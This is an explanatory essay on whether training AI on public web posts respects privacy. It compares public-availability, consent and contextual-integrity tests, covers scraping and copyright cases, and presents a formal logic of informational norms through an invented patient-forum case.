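# Contextual integrity and research ethics as tests for reusing public data to train AI

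## How public posts become training data, and what a norm violation is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, most of it copied from the public web. The people who wrote that text were writing for other readers, such as customers, fellow patients, fans of the same band, or a few friends who knew the blog's address. People disagree about whether developers do anything wrong by training on it, and two older sets of ideas are relevant. One is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that personal information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. The other is research ethics, whose practitioners have decades of experience with scientists who want to reuse data that people gave for another purpose. Before applying either, we need to know what happens to a post after its author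 publishes it and who holds it at each stage.

### From a forum post to a chatbot's answer

In an invented case from 2016, a woman with a rare thyroid disorder writes under a pseudonym on a patient forum that anyone can read without logging in. She mentions her drug, its effect on her moods, the town where she teaches and her sister's diagnosis. She is the author, but the post also contains information about her sister, who wrote nothing. The forum's owner is the host site, which stores the post, shows it to visitors and sets the terms of service. The owner may also put up a robots.txt file, a short notice listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. *The Great Scrape*, a California Law Review article on the conflict between scraping and privacy law, describes that file as a courtesy with no legal force, though many bots honour it.

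A crawler then scrapes the woman's post. Scraping is the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites, and the most important scraper for openly documented models belongs to Common Crawl, a US non-profit founded in 2007. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to its description of itself, reposted in beSpacific's *Common Crawl*. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single crawl gathered 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, with 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Anyone may download the files, and *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web-scale text, notes that Common Crawl's terms permit any purpose, including commercial ones. Common Crawl therefore does not know what its copy of the woman's post will be used for.

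A dataset maker turns the raw captures into clean text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl dumps, running to the end of 2024, and then pruned them. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, finds the core design of such pipelines "largely homogeneous", built on general rules that discard repetitive pages, pages in the wrong language and pages below a rough quality threshold. In the pipeline that *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes for a Turkish language model, software extracts the main text, verifies the language, applies quality rules, checks for boilerplate, masks personal identifiers, scores what is left with a trained classifier and finally removes near-duplicates.

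None of those steps deals with the terms on which people shared their pages. If the forum's footer asks visitors not to quote members elsewhere, the footer is probably removed along with the menus. Masking typically catches strings with a fixed form, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, but not ordinary words such as the town, the job and the diagnosis. Dates tend to be lost too. *CORTEX* compares five pipelines and reports that only its own extracts a page's metadata, such as its publication date; the other four include C4 and FineWeb, two well-known web datasets. If the woman deletes her post in 2020, earlier crawls still contain it.

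The developer mixes this text with other material and begins pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training software adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the error. One post changes those parameters very slightly, and usually nobody could find its trace afterwards. Sometimes, though, a model memorises a passage, storing it closely enough to reproduce it. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, King and Saade (2026) note that material the model processes late in training may be more likely to be memorised, and so may uncommon material, which would include a post about a rare disorder.

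In the last step, a user types a question and gets an answer. The answer may repeat the post word for word, though this is unlikely for any given post. It may also contain an inference. King and Saade warn that models can help users identify the person behind a pseudonym or guess at traits the person never stated. The user cannot tell which forum, if any, a sentence came from.

Much of this account comes from open projects, because the large commercial developers disclose little about their sources. King and Saade list several sources of training data besides the open crawl: licensed material (Google pays for Reddit's content), data from brokers, posts that platforms such as Meta already hold, and users' conversations with chatbots. They report that six major US developers use those conversations for further training by default.

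### Secondary use

Training AI on public posts is a secondary use of data, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one for which someone first shared or collected it. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. For example, epidemiologists find drug side effects in billing records, and search engines copy nearly every public page so that people can find it. *The Great Scrape* distinguishes search from most other scraping because a search engine sends readers back to the site it copied, whereas scraping to extract data, in the article's view, benefits only the scraper. That seems right about host sites but less clearly right about the people who wrote the posts, some of whom use the resulting models every day.

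The MegaFace database illustrates why secondary use worries people. Researchers at the University of Washington built this collection of over 4 million face images to train facial recognition, partly from old photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. As King and Saade recount, *New York Times* reporters in 2019 traced pictures of young children back to the people who had posted them, many of whom were the children's parents. None of them knew the pictures had been used this way, and some of the children, by then teenagers or older, resented it.

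The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity in a 2004 article and then in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). A context is a sphere of social life, such as health care or education, with its own roles, practices, purposes and norms. Its informational norms are shared expectations about how information may be passed on. For example, a patient tells her doctor about her moods, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's headteacher. On this account, privacy is respected when information flows according to the context's legitimate norms, and it has little to do with secrecy. An assessor checks this by describing the flow under five parameters (who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it is passed on) and comparing it with the norm.

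An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that applies research ethics to studies of human subjects, usually at a university or hospital. IRBs operate chiefly in the United States, under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. Their members consider the risks to the people studied, the knowledge the research might produce, and consent. Reuse of existing data is awkward for them to review because the people concerned are absent, often number in the thousands, and agreed to a different use or to none. Commercial model training mostly falls outside the boards' authority, but the questions they ask may still apply to it.

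### Unlawful, norm-breaking, wrong

People arguing about training data often conflate three questions: whether the reuse is lawful, whether it breaks a norm that people hold, and whether it is wrong all things considered.

Legality varies by place and by statute. *The Great Scrape* notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation largely covers public personal data, while some other privacy laws exclude it. The article also describes decades of litigation over scraping that has settled little. In most of the cases, companies sued other companies over property or contract claims, and the people whose data was at stake were rarely represented. So a court in one country might allow the thyroid post to be copied and a regulator in another might forbid it, even though the forum's members expect the same of each other in both countries.

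A norm violation is a departure from one of those shared expectations. A practice does not violate a norm just because one person dislikes it or because it breaches the site's terms. For example, a firm that scrapes bus timetables against the operator's terms may be in breach of contract, but it has not violated any passenger's expectations about personal information.

People's surprise at a use of their data also doesn't prove that the use violates a norm. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, argues in *Large language models and data protection* that people who put their words online before 2022 could not have expected language-model training. This is a strong argument about consent, since nobody agrees to a use they have never heard of, but it is weaker evidence of a broken norm. People who wrote on message boards in the early 1990s did not foresee full-text search either,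 and most later posters have come to accept it. Someone posting in 2026 may also fully expect a company to scrape her words and still think that the company has no business doing so. King and Saade therefore conclude too quickly that repurposing data for training "violates the original context". Some repurposing does, but showing that a given case does requires naming the norm and showing that the flow of data departs from it.

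A practice can violate a norm without being wrong. Nissenbaum treats a departure from an established norm as a prima facie violation, which counts against a practice until someone justifies it. For example, a reporter who scrapes a forum where surgeons swap photographs of unconscious patients breaks the surgeons' norm but is right to do so. People can also do harm by following an informational norm, such as a profession's custom of keeping quiet about colleagues' misconduct. *The Great Scrape* considers whether scraping is justified when it asks lawmakers to encourage scraping in the public interest and restrict scraping for harmful uses, regardless of what the site's users expected.

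Copyright, the basis of the best-known American lawsuits over training, protects expression and the market for it. The parent who took a photograph, not the child in it, normally owns the copyright. Facts have no copyright, so a chatbot that disclosed the teacher's diagnosis in fresh words would not infringe. US judges decide disputes over copying under the fair use doctrine, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market, but they have not yet settled how it applies to training. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, according to the case summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*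 (2026) calls the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. A second California judge also found fair use, for Meta, but only because the plaintiffs had not made the case that machine-written books would dilute the market for theirs, a harm he thought "highly relevant" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). On September 29, 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that the tool was not generative AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the biggest dispute, the combined suits of authors and newspapers against OpenAI and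 Microsoft, was still awaiting a fair use ruling in mid-November. That ruling will do little to establish whether anyone wronged the woman on the thyroid forum.

### What a workable test must do

A developer who wants to respect informational norms needs a test that gives a definite answer for each page: use it, leave it out, or use it on stated conditions. Nobody can build a filter from the conclusion that there are considerations on both sides, though that may well be true.

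It also has to give the same answer to different assessors. If one reviewer clears the patient forum and another excludes it, the result depends on the reviewer, and developers in a hurry will learn to ask the more lenient one. To measure consistency, two teams can assess the same thousand pages and count how often they agree.

Scale is a harder problem. A person spending ten seconds on each page and working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 3,000 years to review the August 2026 crawl alone. Software would have to do nearly all of the judging, and an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 2.14 million misjudged pages. Applying a test to whole sites instead of pages would reduce the count to 40.2 million hosts, but it would treat a forum's recipe thread and its bereavement thread alike.

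The test also has to work before collection, because later remedies are poor. Once Common Crawl publishes an archive, copies spread beyond its control. Privacy International points out that once a developer has trained on a page, it is not obvious how the company could find, correct or delete what the parameters retain. But a judgement about norms depends on what the page contains, who will use it and for what purpose. Before fetching a page, a crawler has only its address, the site's robots.txt file and whatever earlier visits turned up, not the page's contents. In Common Crawl's case, nobody knows who will end up using the page or for what. A developer who downloads the archive later does know the purpose and can at least run the test before training, though the first copy already exists by then.

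These requirements don't test whether the answers are right. The rule "use everything that is public" meets all four, and so does "use nothing". The requirements become harder to meet when a test also has to track the norms people hold. Accurate judgements depend on details such as who the forum was for and what its members took for granted, which assessors disagree about and software handles worst.

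## Two simpler tests: public availability and consent

Two simpler rules would spare developers from finding out what a forum's members expect of one another. The first lets anyone reuse whatever people have made public, and the second forbids reusing information about a person without that person's consent. Most public argument about training data relies on one of these rules, often without stating it.

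### The case for free reuse

The woman on the thyroid forum could have written to a friend or joined a group that requires a login, but she chose a page that anyone can read. American judges have often treated that choice as decisive. Woodrow Hartzog's *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019) cites a 2009 California case in which a woman had posted a piece about the town of Coalinga on MySpace and someone else publicized it further, adding her surname. The court held that no reasonable person would have expected privacy on "a hugely popular internet site". Many researchers reason the same way. Elisa Orrù's *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?* reports on a review of 132 articles that analysed social media posts and blogs. Two thirds of them did not discuss ethics, and those that did justify using the posts mostly said that the posts were public.

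The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes the related technical point that scraping is "simply machine-automated web browsing" and records only what a human visitor could copy by hand. If reading the thyroid forum wrongs nobody, it is hard to see why reading it faster with a machine would. Hartzog and his co-author Daniel Solove quote the group's claim about scraping in *The Great Scrape* in order to dispute it.

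Copying without permission also produces much that people value. Cory Doctorow defends it in Pluralistic's 2023 essay *How To Think About Scraping*. He says linguists used to know formal prose far better than casual speech, because recording and transcribing conversation was slow and expensive. Public chatter on the internet gave them their first large collection of informal language, from people who were often anonymous and too numerous to contact. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, has ignored robots.txt files on news sites since 2017 so that readers can catch publishers who quietly rewrite their articles. In Austria, the technologist Mario Zechner collected grocery chains' prices and, according to Doctorow, showed that the chains were colluding. Zechner used the chains' own data interfaces, but Doctorow thinks he should scrape their websites if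 they cut off his access.

Doctorow extends the defence to language models, which exist because developers scraped vast amounts of text. His example is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work on war crimes. The group and the Colombian organisation Dejusticia merged over 100 databases on Colombia's civil war and, by his account, used a large language model to estimate the likelihood that right-wing militias or FARC guerrillas had carried out each killing. The findings became important evidence in the country's truth and reconciliation proceedings.

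That is one admirable use among thousands, and it doesn't show whether any developer needed the thyroid forum. Doctorow also doesn't think that public data is free for every purpose. He condemns Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to build a face search engine for police forces and other clients, and studios that want to replace writers with models. He calls it a con when companies present the good and bad uses of scraping as a package. He thinks a strong privacy law could put Clearview out of business and leave the linguists alone, and that labour law would protect writers better than copyright does. So even Doctorow, an enthusiastic defender of scraping, judges it by what the scraper does with the data. He gives examples but no rule, so a legislature would still have to define what separates a linguist's archive of tweets from Clearview's archive of faces.

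### What "public" means

Hartzog argues that nobody knows what "public" means and finds three uses of the word in American law and everyday speech. It can be a description, covering information that is freely accessible, widely known or of interest to society. It can be a designation, as when a legislature declares certain records open to all. Or it can mean "not private", in which case a judge who rules that information is not private because it is public is using a circular argument.

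The thyroid post shows how much these meanings differ. Anyone can open the page, but perhaps forty people have read it. Society has no particular interest in one teacher's moods, and no authority has weighed the risks and declared the page open for all uses. People disagree about whether the post is "not private".

In 2016 a group of Danish researchers released data they had scraped from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid. It included users' answers about drug use and sexual preferences, and the researchers made no attempt to hide who the users were. When critics on Twitter objected, one of the researchers replied that the data was "already public". But the users had written for people looking for a date, and now anyone, including an employer or a relative, could download all of it.

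Those users lost practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is public in principle but takes effort to find. Solove and Hartzog give the example of people taking out the rubbish in pyjamas because probably nobody will be looking. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar interest in 1989, after reporters asked for the criminal histories that the FBI had compiled on individuals. The reporters argued that the entries came from public records. The Court saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse", and it allowed the government to withhold the files. Solove and Hartzog consider the ruling relevant to scraping, though it concerned what a government must release and does not settle what a private company may collect.

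The obscurity argument is most convincing against scrapers that organise data by person. A face search engine puts a stranger's scattered photographs in one place, much as the FBI's files did with arrests. A pretraining corpus also combines billions of pages, but it doesn't gather the pages about the thyroid patient into a file, and training mixes her post with everything else. The risk to her obscurity comes later, if the model memorises her post or a user tries to identify her. That risk is a good reason to restrict what models reveal, but a weaker reason to keep the post out of training. Solove and Hartzog would answer that the law often works best when it intervenes at the moment of scraping, because later uses are harder to control, and that automation makes scraping so easy that it is a different kind of activity from reading by hand.

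### Scraping as a privilege

Solove and Hartzog nevertheless reject a ban on scraping because it would damage search, journalism and research, and favour big platforms that already hold enormous amounts of user data. A ban in only some countries would also skew models towards the others. If scraping were lawful in the United States but not in Europe, for example, models would be trained disproportionately on Americans' data.

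Solove and Hartzog propose to treat the mass scraping of personal data as a privilege that a company would earn by showing in advance that the scraping serves the public interest. Efficiency at work or smoother shopping would not qualify, and a promise to improve people's health would need evidence. The scraping must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society. Its benefits to the public must outweigh the risks and be at least in proportion to what the scraper gains. Solove and Hartzog also want an open and representative process for deciding which uses qualify, and they want scraped data to keep the legal protections that other personal data has, except where those protections would defeat another public interest. Host sites would have to take reasonable precautions against harmful scrapers, as they do against hackers.

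This works well for Doctorow's examples. The price monitor and the news archive would probably pass, and lawmakers could exclude face databases with a flat rule against scraping for biometric purposes, as Solove and Hartzog suggest. A general-purpose language model is much harder to judge, because the same model drafts advertising copy, explains blood tests to patients and sorts evidence of massacres, and its developer cannot know at the time of scraping which uses will dominate. *The Great Scrape* concedes that the public interest is contested and calls for public deliberation about specific contexts, but two panels deliberating in good faith could still easily disagree about whether the same chatbot passes.

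Comparing the public benefit with the scraper's own gain is also odd. If a model greatly benefits the public but benefits its developer even more, it isn't clear why the public should reject it. A company with a large legal department will also prove public benefit more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory, so the proposal could give big firms some of the same advantage that was an objection to a ban.

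Some developers and commentators defend mass scraping on the grounds that nobody can build a large language model without it. Sherman (2025), in *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, an analysis for the US privacy group EPIC, objects that this "necessity" ends the discussion before anyone has weighed the drawbacks. By the same reasoning, he notes, it is "necessary" to photograph every American, since nationwide facial recognition wouldn't work otherwise. He also sees a double standard in OpenAI's investigation of whether the Chinese company DeepSeek obtained "unauthorized" access to OpenAI's data. That comparison is imperfect, because DeepSeek was suspected of using OpenAI's programming interface, not of copying public web pages. But Sherman's objection to the necessity argument is sound, because needing data does not by itself entitle a company to take it.

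### Asking people first

If public availability is not enough to justify reusing data, another test is whether people have consented. The philosopher Thomas Ploug argues for a consent requirement in *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023). He begins with studies suggesting that machine learning can predict depression from people's Instagram photos and tweets. Such predictions expose people to social control and stigma, including self-stigma, and Ploug argues that several features of AI profiling make this exposure worse than in other kinds of data processing. After weighing further reasons for and against protection, he concludes that people should have a new right not to be profiled by AI from public data without their explicit informed consent. He thinks European data protection law does not already guarantee this right. The right is *pro tanto*, meaning that weightier considerations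 can override it.

Holm replied to Ploug's article in *Should People Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023). Ploug summarises two objections from that reply in *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023). The first is that people sometimes have reason to prefer that those who try to control them rely on accurate predictions. For instance, an insurer that will sort its applicants anyway might treat a healthy applicant better if it uses a good model than if it guesses from her postcode. The second is that it is unfair to burden individuals with deciding whether to consent. Ploug rejects both objections, but the burden looks real when refusing could put someone at a disadvantage, as in a job application.

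Ploug's right concerns profiling, so it would not stop a developer from training on the thyroid post. It would apply if someone used a model to infer the teacher's mental health from what she wrote. Amnesty International objects to the training itself. Its *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) announced a briefing in May 2026 called *Unlawful by design*. The briefing covers the models behind popular tools, including GPT-3, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Amnesty says developers of such systems take billions of posts and images, often without the explicit consent of the people who made them or appear in them. It also blames web data for racial and gender stereotypes in the models' output. The briefing concludes that standalone systems based on unlawful scraping are "fundamentally incompatible" with international human rights law. Amnesty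 wants states to prohibit such systems and companies to stop scraping personal data for training without consent. Of the six model developers it wrote to, only OpenAI and Meta had replied by publication.

Amnesty International defines unlawful web scraping as "the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web". That definition mentions neither personal data nor consent, so it would cover a developer who scraped only bus timetables. The proposed prohibition would also cover a chatbot but not a word processor with optional AI features, even if both ran the same model. If the wrong lies in how developers collected the data, the product that uses the model should not matter.

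A requirement of consent before training would be hard to meet because a single crawl covers tens of millions of hosts, and many of the people who wrote on them used pseudonyms, have since changed e-mail addresses or have died. Orrù asks how people could check whether someone is using their old posts, possibly years later and for purposes they have never heard of, and how a company could find out who had agreed. The Dutch data protection authority believes that private scrapers cannot, in practice, rely on consent. Host sites could collect it for the scrapers by adding a clause to their terms or a button to the login page, but Solove and Hartzog regard most consent of this sort as a fiction. People click "accept" without understanding what follows, and the site can then sell their posts without giving them a say in the deal.

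One person's consent also does not cover the other people mentioned in a post. The teacher can consent to the use of information about her own symptoms but not about her sister's diagnosis. If the disorder is hereditary, her own diagnosis is also evidence about her relatives. Orrù notes that Ploug acknowledges this problem without explaining how a consent rule would deal with it. Asking everyone a post mentions for consent would be worse, because a company would have to contact strangers and tell them that somebody had written about their illness online.

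A universal consent rule would also give a veto to people who should not have one. The surgeons who swap photographs of unconscious patients would never agree to let a reporter scrape them, and the publishers who secretly rewrite their articles would refuse to have them archived.

### Orrù's mixed position

Orrù sorts the ethical and legal literature on public data into arguments from consent, from the difference between data and information, and from context. She rejects consent as the main safeguard because it relies on individuals to police government agencies and large technology companies. She builds her own position from the other two arguments.

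The distinction between data and information comes from the German legal scholar Marion Albers. Data are signs recorded on some carrier, and information is the meaning that somebody draws from them in a particular social setting. A man might post a photograph of himself at a party to tell his friends that he was there. The photograph also contains the geometry of his face, which he never thought of sharing. Stephan Schindler and Gerrit Hornung, whose work Orrù discusses, argue that because extracting those measurements takes a special technical process, he evidently did not mean to publish them. On this account, reuse breaches privacy when someone extracts sensitive information from data that people shared to convey something else.

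This argument is useful for language models. A developer who uses the thyroid post to teach a model English grammar, or the usual side effects of a drug, extracts nothing about the teacher that she did not mean to share, whereas a user who gets the model to guess her name does extract such information. Orrù nevertheless finds the argument incomplete. Its proponents do not make clear whether they want to protect only sensitive information or everything people did not intend to share, or whether any statistical analysis counts as a special technical process. And if sensitivity depends on the use, assessors must either judge each case after the data has been used or rely on a list of known bad purposes, which will miss new ones.

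The argument from context is Nissenbaum's, and Orrù cites Hannah Brown and colleagues, who applied it to language models in 2022. They argued that developers cannot protect privacy just by deleting private passages from the training data, because whether a passage is private depends on where it appears and who is using it. Orrù values having a change of context as a general warning sign, which does not require a list of forbidden uses. But she worries that Nissenbaum's approach is not open enough to legitimate changes in the norms.

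Under Orrù's combined test, using public data in a different context from the one in which people shared it calls for extra caution. Whoever wants the data must show convincingly that the new use fits the norms of the original context. An assessor judges this by looking at what information the new use would extract and whether extracting it is consistent with those norms. Orrù gives legislatures a role throughout, since she thinks they should shape how data moves and can change informational norms by democratic means. She offers European data protection law as a partial success. Most websites still nudge people into accepting cookies, but people now know that cookies are not supposed to be the legal default.

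Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense, since the developer knows most about the planned use. For model training, though, a change of context is almost useless as a warning sign. A training set is a different context from a patient forum, a recipe blog and a dating site alike, so nearly every page in a crawl would call for caution. The developer would then have to compare the new use with the original norms of millions of sites, and Orrù leaves practical guidance for doing so to later work.

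### Equally public, differently received

Orrù's most telling examples are two services that looked for signs of suicide risk on social media. Samaritans Radar, a plug-in from the British charity Samaritans, alerted Twitter users when an account they had chosen to monitor showed signs of suicidal intent. The charity withdrew it within days after widespread criticism. Live for Tomorrow, a similar chat service in New Zealand, was reportedly widely accepted. Public availability cannot explain the difference. It more likely arose from who learned of the risk and what they could do with that knowledge. A Twitter user who installed Radar might be a worried friend or a vindictive former partner, whereas a chat service can at least offer the person help.

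Researchers doing similar work have also reached opposite conclusions. One team built a classifier to detect autism from tweets, hoping to make screening affordable, and then deleted the data and the models. In an *Addendum* to their study, they explain that they had not obtained explicit consent and that insurers, colleges or governments could misuse such a tool. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (2026) describes a comparable project using public Reddit posts. It acknowledges that users may not expect their posts to inform mental health algorithms, but the project went ahead with anonymised data after an institutional review board exempted it. Both projects would pass a public-availability test and fail a consent test, so neither test explains why a careful researcher might treat them differently.

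A better test must also explain why people objected so much more to Clearview's use of public photographs than to ChatGPT's use of public text. Clearview prompted coordinated complaints to data protection authorities in several European countries. When Orrù was writing, criticism of ChatGPT mostly concerned other matters, such as intellectual property and the chatbot's effect on schools. Perhaps people saw less harm in a machine that learns from their writing than in one that recognises their faces. But many may not have known that their posts were in the training data, so their silence may not have meant that they accepted this use.

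## How contextual integrity judges a flow of information

Contextual integrity can distinguish Samaritans Radar from the New Zealand chat service because it requires an assessor to specify the recipient, among other things. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out the theory as four theses, each building on the one before. She explains that it began as an attempt to understand what people felt computers and networks were threatening, so it should be judged by how well it accounts for their complaints.

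### The four theses

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Nissenbaum uses "flow" for any passage of information from one party to another, because "share" and "collect" carry assumptions. She does not think that gathering information about people is wrong in itself, or that withholding it should be the default. Under her definition, a tenant who shows a landlord proof of income gives up no privacy, and a developer who copies personal information does not violate anyone's privacy by that fact alone. The definition also changes the familiar argument that society must trade privacy against security or public health, which usually assumes that privacy means stopping information.

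Under the second thesis, a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least does not contravene them. These norms can be unwritten, approximate or purely local. They explain why people feel betrayed when a friend repeats the details of their troubled marriage, and why voters expect officials not to know how they voted but expect to know how their representatives voted. Nissenbaum disagrees with "notice and choice", the approach behind most website privacy policies, under which a company has respected privacy once it has told people what it does and let them refuse. She holds that some flows are inappropriate no matter how carefully the company followed this procedure.

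Whether a flow of information is judged appropriate depends largely on what counts as its context. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, discusses the consumer privacy principles that the Obama White House published in 2012, which included "respect for context". Companies commenting on the plan took "context" to mean a technical platform, an industry or a business model. But if a company's business model defines the context, the company sets its own norms. Nissenbaum insists that a context is a social sphere, and in 2019 she added that its purposes and values define it. The thyroid forum therefore belongs to health care, or more narrowly to mutual help among patients. If a developer could define the forum's context as "the open web" instead, reusing its posts would be much easier to justify.

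The third thesis is that a complete norm has five parameters: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle. Nissenbaum's example from 2015 is a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the information is the contents of a credit report. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information moves, in this case the applicant's signed waiver. Transmission principles include consent, confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity. Subjects, senders and recipients are identified by their roles, so it matters whether someone receives a diagnosis as a doctor or as an employer, even if she is both.

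Filling in all five parameters exposes changes that other tests miss. Street cameras, for example, end reciprocity, because people on the street cannot see who is watching them. Defenders of the cameras overlook this when they say that passers-by could always see one another. When the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, people were angry both that it had bypassed their consent and that a firm of that kind had the data at all. Leaving a parameter blank makes the description ambiguous. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) complain in *Position* that much research on language models does this, for example by protecting a list of "sensitive" information types and calling the result contextual integrity. Nissenbaum does allow a parameter to be left out when the setting fixes its value, as in a hospital's records system, where the subject is nearly always a patient.

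The fourth thesis concerns whether the norms themselves deserve respect. If the US Census Bureau passed its raw data to the immigration service, or a priest repeated a confession, each flow would be a prima facie violation. The assessor would then evaluate the flow in three layers. The first covers the interests of everyone affected: what they gain, what they risk and how their relative power shifts. The second covers ethical and political values, such as autonomy and free speech, and whether the burdens fall on people who get none of the benefits. The third, distinctive layer covers the functions, purposes and values of the context.

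Medical confidentiality shows what the third layer adds. An argument about interests alone weighs patients' fear of embarrassment against employers' desire for healthy staff, and either side might win. But patients who expect their records to leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Leaks therefore undermine the purpose of health care. Ballot secrecy has a similar defence, since it protects democracy as well as the individual voter. The purposes of a context can also justify sharing information against a person's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may have to report a patient's illness to public health officials, even if the patient objects, so that the officials can trace an infection or a toxic chemical.

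### Why established norms get the benefit of the doubt

When a new practice breaks an established norm, the assessor starts by favoring the norm. Nissenbaum calls this conservative and defends it because people with different interests have usually lived with the norm and adjusted it, so it probably represents a "settled accommodation" among them. Someone introducing a new database has seen only some of the considerations that shaped the norm.

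A new flow can still be preferred to an old one, because the assessor compares them on all three layers and recommends whichever is morally better. Nissenbaum expects the new flow to be preferred often, since many old flows survived only because earlier technology was limited. Some practices, however, have no real predecessor. In 2015 she pointed out that much of what alarms people breaks no explicit norm, because nobody could previously have imagined the flow. In 2019 she concluded that the assessor can then map the new flow and evaluate it directly, without comparing it to an older practice. A developer therefore has to justify scraping the forum if it breaks a norm, but if no norm covers it, there is no initial presumption for or against it.

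Nissenbaum anticipates the objection that norms become established because they suit the powerful, and says critical theorists may call her settled accommodation a naive fiction. She replies that she hopes a clear-eyed evaluation is as likely as any other method to reveal "the tyranny of convention". The second layer does allow an assessor to condemn a norm as unjust, but in practice an evaluation tends to begin when a new technology disturbs a norm, so an unjust norm that nothing disturbs may never be reviewed.

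In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis raises a different worry about power. Diamantis imagines honest judges applying the theory in lawsuits between individuals and companies that want their data. The theory is complex and relies on facts about society, which would favour the party that can pay for experts and comes back to court year after year. For instance, a search company that broke a norm by sharing people's queries could argue that the sharing served those people's research. Diamantis fears that companies would persuade courts to abandon good norms, whereas the critical theorists fear that bad norms would stay in place. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better.

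Neither criticism weakens the presumption much in the case of the thyroid forum, because patients made the forum's norms and the presumption protects those patients against a richer party. The greater danger is that scraping will itself become the established practice. If developers copy forums for another ten years and members get used to it, an assessor in 2036 might find a norm that permits scraping and presume in its favor.

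### Norms as formulas

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, translated part of the theory into logic so that software could check whether an organisation follows a set of norms. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) restates and extends the model.

The model contains agents, such as patients and hospitals, whose roles can change. Agents send messages, and each message carries types of information about a subject. A history, which the researchers call a trace, alternates between states and actions. A state records who holds which role and who knows what, and an action, such as sending a message, changes the state.

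Norms come in two kinds. A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds. HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, contains one that lets hospitals disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm allows a transmission only if some condition holds, as when HIPAA requires a patient's authorisation before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. Write φ⁺ for the positive norms that apply to a transmission and φ⁻ for the negative ones. The transmission complies if this is true:

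(φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₘ⁻)

The sign ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", so a transmission must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. A history complies when all its transmissions do. If a hospital sends therapy notes to another clinic for treatment but has no authorisation, the transmission satisfies the positive norm but breaks the negative one, so the history does not comply.

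Some norms require action before or after information is shared. A bank may have to offer customers an opt-out before it shares their data, and a hospital that lists an unconscious patient in its directory must let the patient object later. Barth and colleagues therefore distinguished two grades of compliance. An action complies weakly if it meets every present requirement, and strongly if it also leaves a way to meet all future ones. If one rule lets a hospital disclose information on condition that it later informs the patient, but another forbids it from ever contacting that patient, the disclosure complies weakly but not strongly.

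Datta and colleagues give a sample policy modelled on HIPAA. With simpler names for its parts, it looks like this:

∀ a, b, m, q, k, t: send(a, b, m, t) ∧ about(m, q, k) → ¬health(k) ∨ (doctor(b, q, t) ∧ purpose(m, treatment)) ∨ ∃ s < t: consent(q, a, b, k, s)

In words, whenever a sends b a message m at time t containing information of type k about a person q, at least one of three conditions must hold: k is not health information; b is q's doctor at that time and the message is for treatment; or q agreed at some earlier time s that a could send b this information. If the thyroid forum were under this policy, the developer's copy of the post would violate it, because the post contains health information, the developer is not the woman's doctor, and she never agreed.

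Two assessors who apply such a formula to the same norms and the same facts will get the same result, a consistency that most ethical theories don't offer. But somebody has to write the norms first. Barth and colleagues took their examples from statutes, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to treating statutes as privacy norms. They point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. The logic also covers only the descriptive half of the theory, so assessors can use it to detect a departure from a norm but not to find out whether the departure is justified.

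The formula is also stricter than Nissenbaum's second thesis in one respect. She accepts a flow that breaks no norm, whereas the compliance condition requires at least one positive norm to permit it. A new kind of flow that no norm yet allows or forbids would pass her version and fail the formal one. AI training was roughly in this position when the woman wrote her post in 2016.

### Whether to add purpose

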